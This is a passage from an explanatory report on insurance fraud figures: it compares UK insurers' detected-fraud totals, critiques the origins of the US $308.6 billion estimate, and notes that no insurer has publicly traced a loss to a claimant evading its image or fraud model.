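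The total also doesn't show how quickly fraud is growing. Araullo reports in *Aviva flags sharp rise in fraudulent insurance claims* that Aviva identified over 12,700 suspect claims worth £127 million in 2024. The value rose by more than 80% in 2025, but that year's figures are the first to include Direct Line, which Aviva bought in July 2025. Totals from different insurers are also hard to compare. Recamara (2026) reports in *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* that Allianz UK identified over 34,200 suspected cases and prevented almost £174 million in losses in 2025. That is almost twice as many cases as Aviva reported for the same year but a smaller sum, probably in part because Allianz includes fraud in policies as well as claims.

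Insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion in 2025, according to market-wide figures from the Association of British Insurers (ABI) reported in Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. Motor insurance accounted for 51,900 of these claims, worth £625 million. The total value rose 14% from £1.18 billion in 2024, although the ABI's *fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion* originally put the 2024 figure at £1.16 billion.

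All these figures count detected fraud, which can rise because fraud increases or because insurers catch more of it. A failing model would lower the figures. In the illustration, the insurer detects £2.4 million of fraud in both its best and worst years.

Estimates of undetected fraud vary. According to Insurance Times' *Claims director says insurer is ‘committed to tackling fraud in the strongest means possible’*, the ABI thought that the value of undetected fraud might be similar to the £1.16 billion detected in 2024. The law firm Weightmans cites an estimate of double the detected amount. Insurers would be catching about half of all fraud by value if the ABI is right, and about a third if the higher estimate is right. Nobody can count undetected fraud directly, so neither estimate is a good basis for judging one insurer's model.

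### The origin of the $308.6 billion estimate

Articles about AI and insurance fraud often quote a much larger American estimate of $308.6 billion a year, published in 2022 by the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, an advocacy alliance. In *Health insurance fraud makes premiums more expensive*, Causey (2025), North Carolina's insurance commissioner, puts this at $932.63 per American and cites estimates that fraud adds 20% to insurance bills.

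The Coalition's first estimate, in 1995, was $80 billion. In an article for the claims organisation CLM, the Coalition describes that figure as mostly a "best guess" and calculates that inflation alone would have raised it to $151.2 billion by 2022. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from types of insurance the first estimate largely left out. A team at Colorado State University compiled the new total from existing sources, and industry bodies advised on and reviewed the work.

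| Type of fraud in the 2022 estimate | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Life insurance | 74.7 |
| Medicare and Medicaid | 68.7 |
| Property and casualty | 45.0 |
| Other healthcare | 36.3 |
| Premium avoidance | 35.1 |
| Workers' compensation | 34.0 |
| Disability | 7.4 |
| Car theft | 7.4 |

Life insurance and healthcare make up 58% of the total. Car damage falls within the $45 billion for property and casualty insurance, which also includes homes and businesses.

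Feinman, a law professor at Rutgers, traces that $45 billion to a survey from the late 1980s, in which claims adjusters told the Insurance Information Institute that fraud accounted for about 10% of property and casualty losses. The Colorado team applied that 10% to losses of $450.8 billion. This assumes that the share of fraud has not changed in over 30 years, despite the arrival of the internet and fraud-detection software.

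Feinman also cites much lower figures. The researcher Richard Derrig studied ten years of work by the Massachusetts fraud bureau and found about 25 suspected frauds for every provable one. Even if adjusters were right to suspect 10% of claims, provable fraud would be only 0.4%. That would be about $1.8 billion of the same losses, if provable and suspected frauds were equally expensive. In 2022, insurers referred 3,513 cases to the bureau, which sent 160 to prosecutors.

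Feinman's criticism of the 10% figure is convincing, but the true cost of fraud is probably well above what investigators can prove. He acknowledges that a fraud can be real even if no proof is available, and the bureau cannot count frauds that insurers never suspected.

The $7.4 billion for car theft is harder to defend. Feinman points out that it includes ordinary thefts in which the owner did nothing wrong. In the CLM article, the Coalition replies that insurers investigate thefts for fraud and that everybody pays for thefts through premiums. Those reasons justify counting the thefts as a cost of crime, but not as insurance fraud. The Coalition also concedes that an exact figure for fraud is impossible and says it chose the lower number where it had a choice.

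The American Academy of Actuaries cites a much lower FBI estimate of $400 to $700 a year in extra premiums for the average family, excluding health insurance. The Coalition's estimate is still about $2,460 for a family of four after its two health categories are removed.

The $308.6 billion fraud estimate is of almost no use to an insurer deciding how much to spend on testing an image model. It was published before image generators could fake convincing claim photos, and most of it concerns other kinds of insurance. The insurer would get a much better estimate of the share of its claims that are fraudulent, and of the average wrongful payment, by having investigators check a random sample of its own claims.

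### No public loss from an evaded claims model

No insurer appears to have publicly traced a financial loss to a claimant evading its damage-assessment model or fraud classifier. The closest documented loss is from the appraiser who reused one photograph in 170 claims, but nothing in the account shows that a model assessed the photograph. A few of Sony's altered transactions got past a deployed fraud system, but the researchers submitted them and no insurer lost money.

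The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such losses are rare. An insurer that misses an evasion normally records the claim as genuine. If it discovers the evasion later, it has good reasons to keep quiet, because publicity could help other fraudsters and embarrass the supplier. Proving the cause would require the original upload, the model version that assessed it, the estimate it produced and evidence of what the damage should have cost. Many insurers may not keep all of these.
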